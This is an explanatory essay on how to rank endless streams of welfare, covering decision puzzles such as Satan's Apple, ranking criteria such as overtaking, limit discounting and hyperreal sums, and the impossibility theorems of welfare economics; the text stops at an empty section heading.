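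Planning for a finite period avoids infinite sums but requires choosing an end date. The economist Roy Harrod suggested an atomic explosion that ends the world at some distant time and that, in his words, "would take the place of Bliss". In the log example, moving the explosion from year 1,000 to year 50 makes starting consumption 20 times as high. If the world might continue after the chosen date, the planner also has to decide how much capital to leave behind. Any sensible choice depends on what happens afterwards, so the planner has to consider the endless future again.

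In 1965 Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, asked how low the discount rate could go before there was no best plan. The log planner whose capital earns 5% has no best plan at a discount rate of zero. At a discount rate δ, this planner consumes a fraction δ of the capital each year, so consumption starts at 2 if δ is 2%, at 0.1 if δ is 0.1%, and at nothing if δ is zero. In Koopmans's own model, extra capital brings smaller and smaller returns, which limits how much each person can consume year after year, even if utility has no ceiling. He measured shortfalls from the highest level that people could sustain, and found that an optimal plan exists at a discount rate of zero but not at any rate below it.

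Counting every person equally in a growing population works much like a negative discount rate, which gives later people more weight than earlier ones. If there are 3% more people each year, the total gives each year's average utility 3% more weight than the last. In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans (1975) called the existence of an optimal plan at a discount rate of zero a "narrow escape for virtue", and said that population growth of 3% a year rules out this escape. An optimal plan then requires a discount rate of at least 3%.

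Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains the cause, which Koopmans called "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Suppose 1,000 people each put one unit of consumption into a fund that earns 3% a year, while the population also grows at 3%, so the fund always holds one unit per person. If people spend it after 100 years, about 20,000 of them get a unit each. If they wait 200 years, about 403,000 do. As long as everyone's ordinary consumption stays the same, a unit does as much good later as at the start, so waiting always helps more people and nobody ever gets the splurge. This can happen even if each individual's utility is bounded, because the total grows with the number of people.

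Koopmans thought that an endless future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He pointed out that switching to a horizon of one century brings the splurge back in an arbitrary form, with consumption piling up towards the end of the century as the capital runs out. In the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a participant objected that if people had been optimising throughout an infinite past, positive discount rates would fail as well, leaving zero as the only possible rate in a stationary economy. The mathematics is correct, but nobody can choose the past, and it's hard to see why a planner should include it in the sum.

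Shiell rules out any plan in which consumption per head ever falls. A splurge can't last, so this removes the reason to save for one, and an optimal plan exists again even though everyone counts equally. The early generations build up capital, and the later ones consume as much as the economy can sustain. But someone who wants the largest total would reject this rule, because it forbids one generation to consume extra, even without leaving anyone else worse off, if the next generation would have to return to normal.

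Other economists redefined "best" so that it doesn't require a finite total, most famously with the overtaking criterion. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016) show in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* that some undiscounted growth models have no optimal plan even under that criterion.

### Wine, Purgatory and an apple

Philosophers have described the same problem in simpler stories. In 1983 John Pollock imagined EverBetter wine, which keeps improving as long as it stays in the bottle. An immortal owner can always get a better drink by waiting another day, but an owner who always waits never drinks it.

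*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) tells a nastier story, called Trumped. Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so the deal gives him a net gain equal to one day in Heaven, and he accepts. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. If he stopped after 100 deals, he would spend 100 days in Hell and then 200 in Heaven. But God makes the same offer every evening and he always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

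In another of their puzzles, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) values the first piece, which is half the apple, at 1/2 for Eve, the second at 1/4, and so on, and expulsion at −10. Satan offers the pieces faster and faster, so that he gets through all of them in two minutes. The first ten pieces are worth about 0.999 to Eve in total, and the first twenty slightly more. Taking all of them leaves her with 1 − 10 = −9. Yet taking any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway.

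Two things go wrong in these stories. The first is that there is no best option, since for every number of deals or pieces there is a better number. This can happen without any disaster. Landesman (1995), in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, imagines selling a used car to someone who will pay any sum below $1,000 that the seller names, or a gamble worth such a sum. No price is the best one to ask for, but a seller who settles for $999 gives up less than $1. Landesman notes that the case involves no infinite amount of good, and that he had raised a similar problem for utilitarians in an article on when to terminate a charitable trust.

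The other problem is that the options keep getting better while the option they lead to is terrible. The car sale doesn't have this problem, because the prices approach $1,000, which would be a fine price if it were on offer. The wine, the deals with God, the apple and the log planner's savings all have it. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. If Eve has to name a number of pieces once and for all, she can follow a "good enough" rule, name a large number and be content. But if she decides about one piece at a time, the next piece is still worth having after she has had a good enough number.

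A ceiling on utility doesn't solve either problem in general. Eve's utility can never exceed 1, and she still has no best option and a terrible limit. But a ceiling does make the lack of a best option matter less. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If a life of n years is worth 1 − 1/n, then asking for 1,000 years secures 99.9% of the upper limit. If every year is worth as much as the last, there is no upper limit for a request to approach. They think decision theory can then establish only that two years is a better request than one, three is better than two, and so on.

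### Who is to blame when Eve takes every piece?

Arntzenius and colleagues defend ordinary decision theory, and their defence depends on how Eve makes her choices. Suppose first that she decides all at once which pieces to take. Satan argues that taking piece 1 is better than leaving it, whatever else she does, so she must choose a plan that includes piece 1. He argues the same for every other piece.

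That kind of argument works for finite choices. If someone has a finite wardrobe and their green trousers would improve every outfit that lacks them, they should wear the green trousers, because one outfit must be best and it can't be one that the trousers would improve. With infinitely many plans there may be no best one, and then the argument fails. Eve may choose any large finite number of pieces, though she can always see afterwards that she could have done better.

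If she decides about one piece at a time but can bind herself irrevocably, she commits to taking only the first million pieces and stays in the Garden. A mere resolution isn't enough, because after a million pieces she can still change her mind, and the next piece is worth having. Even a very strong will might not save her. If she has a one in ten million chance of giving in to each later piece, and these chances are independent, she is certain to give in infinitely often.

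The hardest case is an Eve who can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues say that she is rationally required to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, and his piece is good for Eve whatever they do, so he should tell her to take it. Every adviser can reason this way without error. They conclude that people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

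The same analysis applies to Trump, once the story includes enough detail. In the story as told, his mistake is to judge each deal on its own, without asking which later deals he will accept. Accepting a day in Hell for two days in Heaven is worthwhile only if he eventually stops making deals and spends those days in Heaven. If he knew that he would accept every later deal, he would have no reason to expect any days there.

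Meacham finds the defence of Eve too convenient. As he reads it, it relies on the principle that bad results don't count against a theory of choice if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer them. He replies that giving Eve the power to bind herself puts her in a different situation with more options. The fact that she would do well there doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster here. He observes that omniscience would also be useful, but a theory of choice is still at fault if it recommends bad choices to people who lack it.

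The excuse is weaker if some theories let Eve avoid disaster even when she can't bind herself, and Meacham argues that some do. Under what he calls cohesive decision theory, an agent should follow the strategy that looked best at the outset, before she learned anything or made any choices. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do, so Eve can stop after a hundred pieces without any binding.

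Meacham's reply seems right, because a theory should be judged by the cases it covers, but his alternative has problems, some of which he acknowledges. Under it, an alcoholic should go to a bar even if she expects to start drinking there, because the best overall strategy is to go and not drink. It also needs a rule for cases like Eve's, where no strategy is best. Meacham therefore lets agents choose any strategy that scores within a tiny margin of the upper bound, or above some very high score if there is no upper bound. With a margin of a thousandth, Eve could stop after ten pieces. This avoids the terrible limit, but only by accepting a "good enough" option when there is no best one, and it still permits Eve to stop without requiring her to.

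In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) use the apple to question a standard argument about rational preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. A trader can charge them a penny for each swap, and after three swaps they have their original drink back and are three pence poorer. Many philosophers conclude from such "money pumps" that circular preferences are irrational.

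Eve's preferences aren't circular or obviously flawed. She prefers one piece to none, two to one and so on, but she likes having every piece less than having none. Once she has taken them all, she would pay to go back to the start, where Satan could begin again. Bartha and colleagues call the sudden drop in value a discontinuity at infinity. They consider whether Eve could avoid this outcome by binding herself, or by following a theory in which she revises her expectations about her own choice while she is still deliberating. If neither works, they conclude that money pump arguments are invalid, because an agent can be money-pumped without having irrational preferences.

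That conclusion may be broader than necessary. The tea drinker loses money after three trades, whereas Eve loses only by making infinitely many choices. After any finite number of pieces, she is better off than she was at the start. A defender of money pumps could give up the infinite ones and keep the rest. Arntzenius and colleagues take a similar view of a related kind of argument, in which bets that each look favourable add up to a certain loss, as in a series devised by the philosopher Vann McGee. They hold that such arguments have no force when the number of bets is infinite.

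## How can two endless streams of value be ranked?

Ordinary addition can't rank 2 units of utility a year for ever, written (2, 2, 2, …), above (1, 1, 1, …), because both sums are infinite. Cutting the first entry of (1, 1, 1, …) to 0 also leaves the total infinite, so addition doesn't register the loss. A planner who wants the largest total therefore needs another way to compare streams. Economists and decision theorists have proposed several, which all rank (2, 2, 2, …) higher but begin to disagree on pairs that are only slightly harder to compare.

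### Comparing running totals

After T years, (2, 2, 2, …) has a running total of 2T and (1, 1, 1, …) has a running total of T. Neither sum ever finishes, but it's obvious which one is ahead. In 1965 the economists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker used this idea to rank endless plans. Under the overtaking criterion, stream x is better than stream y if, at every date T after some date,

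x1 + x2 + … + xT > y1 + y2 + … + yT.

The catching-up criterion replaces > with ≥. Stream x is then at least as good as y if, after some date, its running total is never behind. It is strictly better if the same isn't true of y. (The names vary. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, use "overtaking" for the version with ≥.)

The overtaking criterion ranks the log planner who saves 99% of income above the one who saves 90%. It needs no discounting and is still sensitive to a change in a single year. It ranks (1000, 1, 1, …) above (0, 1, 1, …) because the first stream's running total is 1,000 higher at every date. Swapping two years within a stream doesn't affect its ranking, because the running total is the same again once both years have passed.

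Ties cause the first problem. Let Odd be the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …), which has value only in odd years, and let Even be (0, 1, 0, 1, …).

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd's running total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Even's running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Odd's lead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Odd's running total is never behind Even's, but Even draws level every second year. The overtaking criterion therefore doesn't rank them, while the catching-up criterion ranks Odd higher. If Odd's first payment were 1.1 instead of 1, its lead would never drop below 0.1, and the overtaking criterion would rank it higher too. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2008), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, object that the catching-up ranking depends on the order of the years. Swapping every odd year with the even year after it, in both streams, turns Odd into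 Even and Even into Odd, which reverses the ranking.

Neither criterion can rank two streams whose running totals keep overtaking each other. Jonsson (2017), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*, gives an example adapted from earlier work by Denardo and Miller. An agent can start collecting 2 units every second year at once, which yields (2, 0, 2, 0, …), or take a payment of c now and start the same stream a year later, which yields (c, 2, 0, 2, …). If c is 1, the running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, … for starting at once and 1, 3, 3, 5, … for waiting, so the choice with the higher total changes every year. The same happens for any c between 0 and 2, so neither choice is at least as good as the other.

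Growth economists often use a weaker test, under which a plan is optimal if no other plan beats it. Both choices pass that test whether c is 0.01 or 1.99, so the agent can't use it to decide when the payment is worth taking.

The overtaking criterion can also give a strict ranking where it arguably shouldn't. The streams (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) and (0, 1/2, 1/4, …) both add up to 1. But the first stream's running total is higher at every date, by an amount that shrinks towards zero, so the criterion ranks it as better. In 1967 David Gale proposed a version of catching up that ignores a lead if it shrinks to zero, and so ranks the two streams as equally good.

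### The long-run average

Another approach is to replace the total with the average utility per year,

(u1 + u2 + … + uT) ÷ T,

and see what number it approaches as T grows. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces the use of this average in sequential decision problems to Ronald Howard in 1960. It gives each stream an ordinary number, so (2, 2, 2, …) gets 2 and (1, 1, 1, …) gets 1. Odd and Even both get 1/2, and so they tie.

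The trouble is that the long-run average ignores anything that happens for only a finite time. The average of (1000, 1, 1, …) after T years is 1 + 999/T, which is 1.999 after a thousand years, about 1.001 after a million, and approaches 1. The average of (0, 1, 1, …) is 1 − 1/T, which also approaches 1, so the two streams tie. They would still tie if the first million years were blissful in one and agony in the other. In Jonsson's example, the agent may turn down the payment of c, however large it is.

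Infinitely many good years can still leave a stream with a long-run average of zero if they are spread thinly enough. Suppose a stream yields 1 in years 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all other years. After T years it has had about √T good years, so its average is about 1/√T. This approaches zero as T grows, so ranking by long-run average puts the stream level with one that yields 0 every year.

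The economist Kensei Nakamura still defends the average in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025). He wants a rule that ranks every pair of streams it covers, and whose rankings don't change abruptly when utilities change slightly. He thinks these properties may be essential for applied economics. To get them without favouring any generation, he weakens strong Pareto. His rule is required to rank a stream higher only when every generation gains at least some fixed amount, so a gain for one generation alone needn't improve a stream's ranking.

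A planner who uses only the average has no reason to prevent a thousand-year famine if the world recovers afterwards, which seems too serious a flaw to accept. The average is more useful as a first test, with another rule to rank the streams that tie.

Some streams have no average, even though their utilities stay between 0 and 1. Suppose utility is 1 for one year, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on. The average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, because each new stretch is long enough to pull it back. Nakamura extends his rule to such streams, but his conditions only put upper and lower bounds on their value.

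### Discounting, with the rate taken to zero

Discounting makes these totals finite but favours earlier years. The obvious compromise is to discount at a very low rate and see what happens as the rate falls to zero. Let β be the weight of a unit next year compared with a unit this year, so that β = e^(−δ). The discounted difference between streams u and v is

(u1 − v1) + β(u2 − v2) + β²(u3 − v3) + …

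As δ falls to zero, β rises to 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld study a rule they call limit-discounted utilitarianism. Under this rule, u is better than v if this difference approaches a positive number or grows without limit, and the two are equally good if it approaches zero.

The streams (1000, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …) differ only in the first year, so their discounted difference is 1,000 at every rate. This separates the pair that tied under the long-run average. For (2, 2, 2, …) and (1, 1, 1, …), the difference is 1/(1 − β), which is 100 at β = 0.99 and grows without limit. For Odd and Even it is

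1 − β + β² − β³ + … = 1/(1 + β),

which is 0.526 at β = 0.9 and 0.5025 at β = 0.99, and approaches 1/2.

Subtracting before taking the limit is important because both values grow without limit as β rises to 1, while the gap between them stays close to a half. At β = 0.99, for example, Odd is worth about 50.25 and Even about 49.75.

Jonsson and Voorneveld explain the 1/2 with their Compensation Principle, under which adding a stream's long-run average in the first year exactly makes up for delaying the stream by one year. Even is Odd delayed by a year, with 0 in the first year. Suppose adding c in that year would make up for the delay. Then adding c in each of the first two years should make up for a two-year delay, giving (c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). This stream differs from Odd only in the first two years, which total 2c instead of 1, so the two are equally good only if c = 1/2.

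The same principle solves Jonsson's example. Taking the payment delays a stream that averages 1 unit a year, so the payment is worth taking if c is more than 1. The overtaking and catching-up criteria could not rank the two options for any c between 0 and 2.

This rule is closely related to the long-run average. Nakamura proves that when a stream has an average, it equals the limit, as β approaches 1, of the discounted total multiplied by 1 − β. He traces this result to the mathematician Georg Frobenius in 1880. The multiplier shrinks to zero, so any finite difference between streams shrinks to zero when multiplied by it. The 1,000 units in the first year become 10 units at β = 0.99 and 1 unit at β = 0.999. Limit-discounted utilitarianism leaves out the multiplier, so it keeps the difference.

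A similar idea appears in the theory of Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action. In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell studied what such an agent should do as the discount rate approaches zero. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it gives the highest expected discounted reward at every β close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls Blackwell optimality perhaps the most selective test of a policy and recommends it for problems with no natural discount rate, but describes the methods for finding such policies as very complicated.

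Blackwell optimality is slightly stricter than the limit rule. Suppose an agent can have one unit of utility either this year or next year, and nothing else. The discounted difference is 1 − β, which is positive for every β below 1 but approaches zero as β approaches 1. The limit rule ranks the two options equally, as an impartial planner should. A Blackwell-optimal agent has to take the unit now, so it is still slightly impatient even as the discount rate approaches zero.

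Is the limit rule just one more arbitrary choice? Jonsson gives some reason to think not. He considers problems with finitely many states and actions, and policies that depend only on the current state. He then asks what any reasonable undiscounted rule would recommend, given five conditions:

- More utility in one year, with no less in any other, makes a stream better.
- Swapping two years within a stream changes nothing.
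- If one stream is better whenever both stop at the same late enough date, it is at least as good when neither stops.
- Delaying both streams by a year, and putting the same utility in the gap, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Adding the same stream to both leaves their ranking unchanged.

If a policy is best under any rule that meets these conditions, it is also best under the limit rule. The overtaking criterion meets them too, but in some problems no policy is best under it.

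Outside such problems, the limit rule has gaps as well. Jonsson and Voorneveld describe a stream with utility 1 in year 4, −1 in year 6, 1 in year 12, −1 in year 24, 1 in year 48, −1 in year 120, and so on, with 0 in all remaining years. The running total stays at 0 or 1 for longer and longer stretches. As the discount rate falls, the stream's discounted value keeps swinging between about 3/4 and 1. The rule therefore can't rank this stream against a single gift of 0.9 in the first year. Fast exponential growth causes a different problem, because the discounted total may already be infinite before the discount rate reaches zero.

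On streams that stay within fixed bounds, though, the limit rule ranks every pair that the overtaking and catching-up criteria rank, and some that they don't. It never reverses their rankings, but it sometimes treats two streams as equally good when those criteria rank one higher. For example, it treats (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) and (0, 1/2, 1/4, …) as equally good.

### Treating infinite totals as numbers

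All these rules avoid assigning a value to an infinite total. Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, quote a 1960 remark by Koopmans that explains why. Without a preference for earlier satisfaction, he wrote, there is "not enough room in the set of real numbers" to label every level of satisfaction an endless future could bring. One response is to use a larger set of numbers.

The hyperreal numbers include all the real numbers, plus infinitely large and infinitely small ones. *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (Pivato, 2008) used them to value endless streams without discounting. In 2025, Ord developed the approach into a general way of evaluating infinite sums.

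The method starts from the running totals, which for (1, 1, 1, …) are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Ord treats this whole sequence as a number, ω (omega), instead of asking what number the totals approach. An ordinary number such as 7 corresponds to the sequence (7, 7, 7, …). The running totals exceed 7 from the eighth place onwards, so ω is greater than 7. By the same reasoning, ω is greater than every ordinary number.

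Arithmetic works place by place. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) sums to ω, and the running totals of (2, 2, 2, …) are twice as large at every place, so (2, 2, 2, …) sums to 2ω. If the first year of (1, 1, 1, …) drops to 0, every running total is lower by 1 and the sum is ω − 1.

| Stream | Running totals | Total after n years | Hyperreal sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, …) | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | n | ω |
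| (2, 2, 2, 2, …) | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2n | 2ω |
| (0, 1, 1, 1, …) | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | n − 1 | ω − 1 |
| (1, 2, 4, 8, …) | 1, 3, 7, 15, … | 2^n − 1 | 2^ω − 1 |

In each of these cases, the hyperreal sum is the formula for the total over the first n years, with ω in place of n. The last stream doubles every year, so neither the average nor the limit rule works for it, but it still has a hyperreal sum.

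### What an ultrafilter decides

The difficult part is saying when one sequence is greater than another. A sequence that is higher at all but finitely many places is clearly greater. But Odd's running totals are higher than Even's at the odd places and equal at the even places. To settle such cases, mathematicians use a free ultrafilter, which sorts every set of places into "large" or "small" by four rules. A set that leaves out only finitely many places is large. For any set, either that set or the set of all other places is large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set is large. The places shared by any two large sets also form a large set.

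One hyperreal number is then greater than another if its sequence is higher at a large set of places. In any ultrafilter, either the set of odd places or the set of even places is large, but not both. Odd beats Even by 1 if the odd places are large, and the two streams tie if the even places are large, so no ultrafilter gives the difference of 1/2 that came from discounting.

Many ultrafilters satisfy the four rules, and nobody can write one out in full, because proving that they exist requires the axiom of choice. Ord therefore prefers to assert only what is true on every ultrafilter and treat the rest as indeterminate.

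This gives back the overtaking criterion, because x has the larger sum on every ultrafilter exactly when its running total is higher than y's at every date after some date. If x overtakes y in this way, it is ahead at all but finitely many dates. Those dates form a large set on every ultrafilter, so x's sum is larger on every ultrafilter. If x instead fails to be ahead at infinitely many dates, those dates form a large set on some ultrafilter, and x's sum isn't larger on that ultrafilter.

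Ord accepts that anyone who only wants to rank streams may as well use the overtaking criterion, but the hyperreals also measure how much better one stream is than another. Adding 7 units in one year raises the sum by 7, and doubling every entry doubles the sum. Dividing the sum by ω gives an average that preserves small changes, so (0, 1, 1, …) averages 1 − 1/ω instead of 1. The stream that yields 1 only in years 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a sum of about √ω, which is greater than any finite amount but less than a millionth of ω.

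Starting a stream later usually changes its value. If (1, 2, 3, …) starts a year later, with 0 in the gap, it becomes (0, 1, 2, 3, …). This has 1 unit less than the original in every year, so the total loss is ω units. Anyone who accepts strong Pareto has to count the delayed stream as worse.

### Ord's list of difficulties

Ord lists six problems with his own theory, the first being that it depends on the ultrafilter. He suggests either leaving some claims indeterminate or averaging over all ultrafilters. Intuitively, half of them should count the odd places as large, so the average would put Odd ahead of Even by 1/2, in agreement with the limit rule. But he doesn't yet know how to define such an average.

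Another problem is that other infinite hyperreals could serve as the stopping point of a sum, and Ord has no principled reason to prefer ω. One reply is that units are always arbitrary, just as people could have picked a different platinum rod to define the metre. If the sums stopped at ω/2, (1, 1, 1, …) would be worth ω/2 and (2, 2, 2, …) would be worth ω, so the second stream would still be twice as good. The reply doesn't help with Odd and Even, because the difference between them depends on whether the stopping point is odd or even.

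A related worry, which Ord calls spillover, is that a sum up to ω covers too much. It includes every ordinary year, but also terms for "years" with infinite numbers, such as those between ω/2 and ω. Stopping earlier wouldn't solve this, because there is no smallest infinite hyperreal.

Two of the problems concern integrals, which replace sums when utility flows continuously. Ord's method checks the running total only at whole-number dates, so it ignores anything that rises and falls back between them. It also needs a rule for how close to get to a point where a function goes to infinity, and his choice of 1/ω is hard to justify.

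Finally, the method can't directly add up a stream whose entries are already infinite. If every year is worth ω, the natural total is ω × ω, or ω². But the running totals of (1, 3, 5, 7, …) are 1, 4, 9, 16, …, so that stream is also worth ω², even though it is worse in every year.

Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) reports that Elias Schmied has called the proposal a real philosophical advance, but also notes that nothing determines which ultrafilter to use. The proposal does seem to be an advance in measuring infinite totals, but using it to rank them either leads back to the overtaking criterion or depends on a choice of ultrafilter that nobody can specify.

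Using infinite numbers doesn't give a planner with an endless horizon a best plan either. If an infinite number ω of generations share a cake of size K0 equally, each gets K0/ω, which is infinitely small. The nearest ordinary number is zero, so again nobody eats. Pivato found a similar result in a model of a growing economy and called it a "Paradox of Eternal Deferral".

The rules give the following verdicts on five pairs of streams.

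| Left against right | Overtaking | Catching-up | Long-run average | Rate taken to zero | Hyperreal sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, …) against (1, 1, 1, …) | left | left | left, by 1 | left, by an unlimited amount | left, by ω |
| (1000, 1, 1, …) against (0, 1, 1, …) | left | left | tie | left, by 1,000 | left, by 1,000 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …) | no ranking | left | tie | left, by 1/2 | left by 1, or a tie, depending on the ultrafilter |
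| (2, 0, 2, 0, …) against (1, 2, 0, 2, …) | no ranking | no ranking | tie | tie | left by 1, or right by 1, depending on the ultrafilter |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) against (0, 1/2, 1/4, …) | left | left (a tie in Gale's version) | tie | tie | left, by 1/2^ω |

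## Why can no ranking be impartial, sensitive and complete at once?

Every rule for ranking endless streams so far has had some fault. Overtaking leaves some pairs unranked, a thousand-year famine doesn't change the long-run average, and hyperreal sums can depend on an ultrafilter that nobody can specify. Since 1965, economists have proved a series of theorems that rule out most rules that would avoid all these faults.

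The theorems combine three requirements. In a complete ranking, any two streams are either equally good or one is better than the other. In a sensitive ranking, people's gains count. The usual version of this requirement, strong Pareto, ranks one stream above another if at least one person has more utility and no one has less. An impartial ranking does not depend on who gets which utility, or when. Finite anonymity requires this only for rearrangements that move finitely many people, while strong anonymity requires it for all rearrangements.

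### One person gains

Suppose there are infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Odd-numbered people have a utility of 1 and even-numbered people have 0, so the world is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). If person 2 rises from 0 to 1, the world becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). Person 2 is better off and nobody is worse off, so by strong Pareto the second world is better.

We can pair each person in the first world with one person in the second who has the same utility. The people at 1 are numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on in the first world, and numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on in the second. Neither list ends, so we can match them in order: 1 with 1, 3 with 2, 5 with 3, 7 with 5. The people at 0 are numbers 2, 4, 6, … in the first world and 4, 6, 8, … in the second, and we can match them the same way. Nobody in either world is left over, so the second world is a rearrangement of the first, and strong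 anonymity makes them equally good. Therefore no ranking, complete or not, can satisfy both conditions.

With finitely many people this could never happen, because the second world would contain one more 1. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, point out that in the infinite case the rearrangement can also go the other way, turning (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). If one world counts as better than another whenever their people can be matched so that nobody is worse off in the first and somebody is better off, then (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is both better and worse than itself.

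Strong anonymity is insensitive to much more than one person's gain. In *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Lauwers (2014) compares a stream where 99 generations in every hundred are at 1 and the rest are at 0 with a stream where only one in every hundred is at 1. Both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so strong anonymity makes them equally good.

Strong anonymity can even treat a gain for everybody as no improvement. In one example, a row of people is endless in both directions, and each person has one more unit of utility than the neighbour on their left: …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. If everyone gets the utility of the neighbour on their right, everyone gains a unit, but the row contains the same utilities as before. Lauwers describes a similar case, by Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel, in which all the utilities lie between 0 and 2. So strong anonymity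 conflicts even with weak Pareto, which makes a stream better only if every person gains.

A different kind of impartiality would ignore delays. But starting (1, 2, 3, …) a year later gives the same stream, (0, 1, 2, 3, …), as taking one unit from every year. Ord argues that the situation doesn't have enough structure for a theory to treat the two cases differently, so any form of Pareto implies that the delay made things worse. This holds only if all we know is the value in each year. If we also knew which people lived in which year, we could see that a delay leaves them all with what they had.

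### Asking for a number

Most economists responded by keeping strong Pareto and asking only for finite anonymity, which requires that swapping two years, or a million, make no difference to the ranking. This seems a modest requirement, and the overtaking criterion already meets it. The remaining question was whether a complete ranking could satisfy both conditions.

Lauwers explains that Koopmans had already derived discounting from five conditions on a complete ranking of bounded streams, none of which explicitly requires impatience. Tiny changes should not cause jumps in the ranking. A change in the first year should sometimes matter. A stream that is at least as high in every year should be at least as good. Years that are the same in both streams should not affect the comparison, and neither should postponing both streams by a year. Together, these conditions imply that the ranking must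 discount later years at a constant rate. Koopmans accepted that the condition about shared years was unrealistic and used it to simplify the problem.

No complete ranking of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 satisfies all three of strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity. The economist Peter Diamond published this result in 1965 and credited it to Menahem Yaari. Suppose a sequence of streams, each exactly as good as a stream x, gets closer and closer to another stream in every year at once. Continuity implies that this other stream is also exactly as good as x.

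An example shows why the three conditions clash. Let the low stream have 0 in the first year and, in the later years, every fraction between 0 and 1 in some order. The high stream is the same but has 1 in the first year, so strong Pareto makes it better. Now shuffle 100 years of the low stream. The first year gets 0.99, the year that had 0.99 gets 0.98, and so on, until the year that had 0.01 gets 0. Finite anonymity makes the shuffled stream exactly as good as the low one, but it is within 0.01 of the high stream in every year. Shuffling 1,000 years in steps of 0.001 brings it within 0.001, and longer shuffles with smaller steps bring it as close as we like. By continuity, the high stream is then only as good as the low one, which contradicts strong Pareto.

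Continuity is a technical condition with little moral content, which makes it tempting to blame. Lauwers adds that whether a ranking is continuous depends on how one measures the distance between streams, and that with one choice of distance every ranking is continuous.

Basu and Mitra therefore dropped continuity in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (2003). They proved that no function can give each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams, and satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The result holds even if utility can take only two values, such as 0 and 1.

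The proof uses a construction by the mathematician Wacław Sierpiński. It starts with a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, beginning 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5. Each real number r between 0 and 1 then defines a stream that has 1 in year n if the nth fraction on the list is below r, and 0 otherwise.

| r | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
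| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The stream for 0.7 has a 1 wherever the stream for 0.5 does, and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Changing one 0 to a 1 in the stream for 0.5 makes it better, but still worse than the stream for 0.7. If the extra 1 is in a year where the 0.7 stream has a 0, a swap can move it to a year where only the 0.7 stream has a 1. There are still infinitely many other years in which the 0.7 stream has a 1 and the improved stream has a 0.

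The same goes for any two values of r. If a function gave each stream a number, every r would have its own gap between the number for its stream and the number for the improved version, and no two gaps would overlap. Each gap would contain at least one fraction that lies in no other gap. But there are more real numbers than fractions, since the fractions fit into one endless list and the real numbers don't, so no such function can exist. This gives a precise meaning to Koopmans's remark that there is not enough room in the real numbers.

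*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2007) proves that replacing strong Pareto with a condition that ignores small numbers of people still leaves no function that works, even without a separate requirement of anonymity. Under this condition, a stream is better if infinitely many generations gain and at most finitely many lose. The motivation is that strong Pareto may be too demanding, because one generation among infinitely many seems negligible. When utilities are only 0 or 1, the running total of any stream that is better in this way eventually becomes higher and stays higher. So no function that gives each stream an ordinary number can agree with all the verdicts of the overtaking criterion, which is one reason Ord needs the hyperreals.

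### A ranking that nobody can write down

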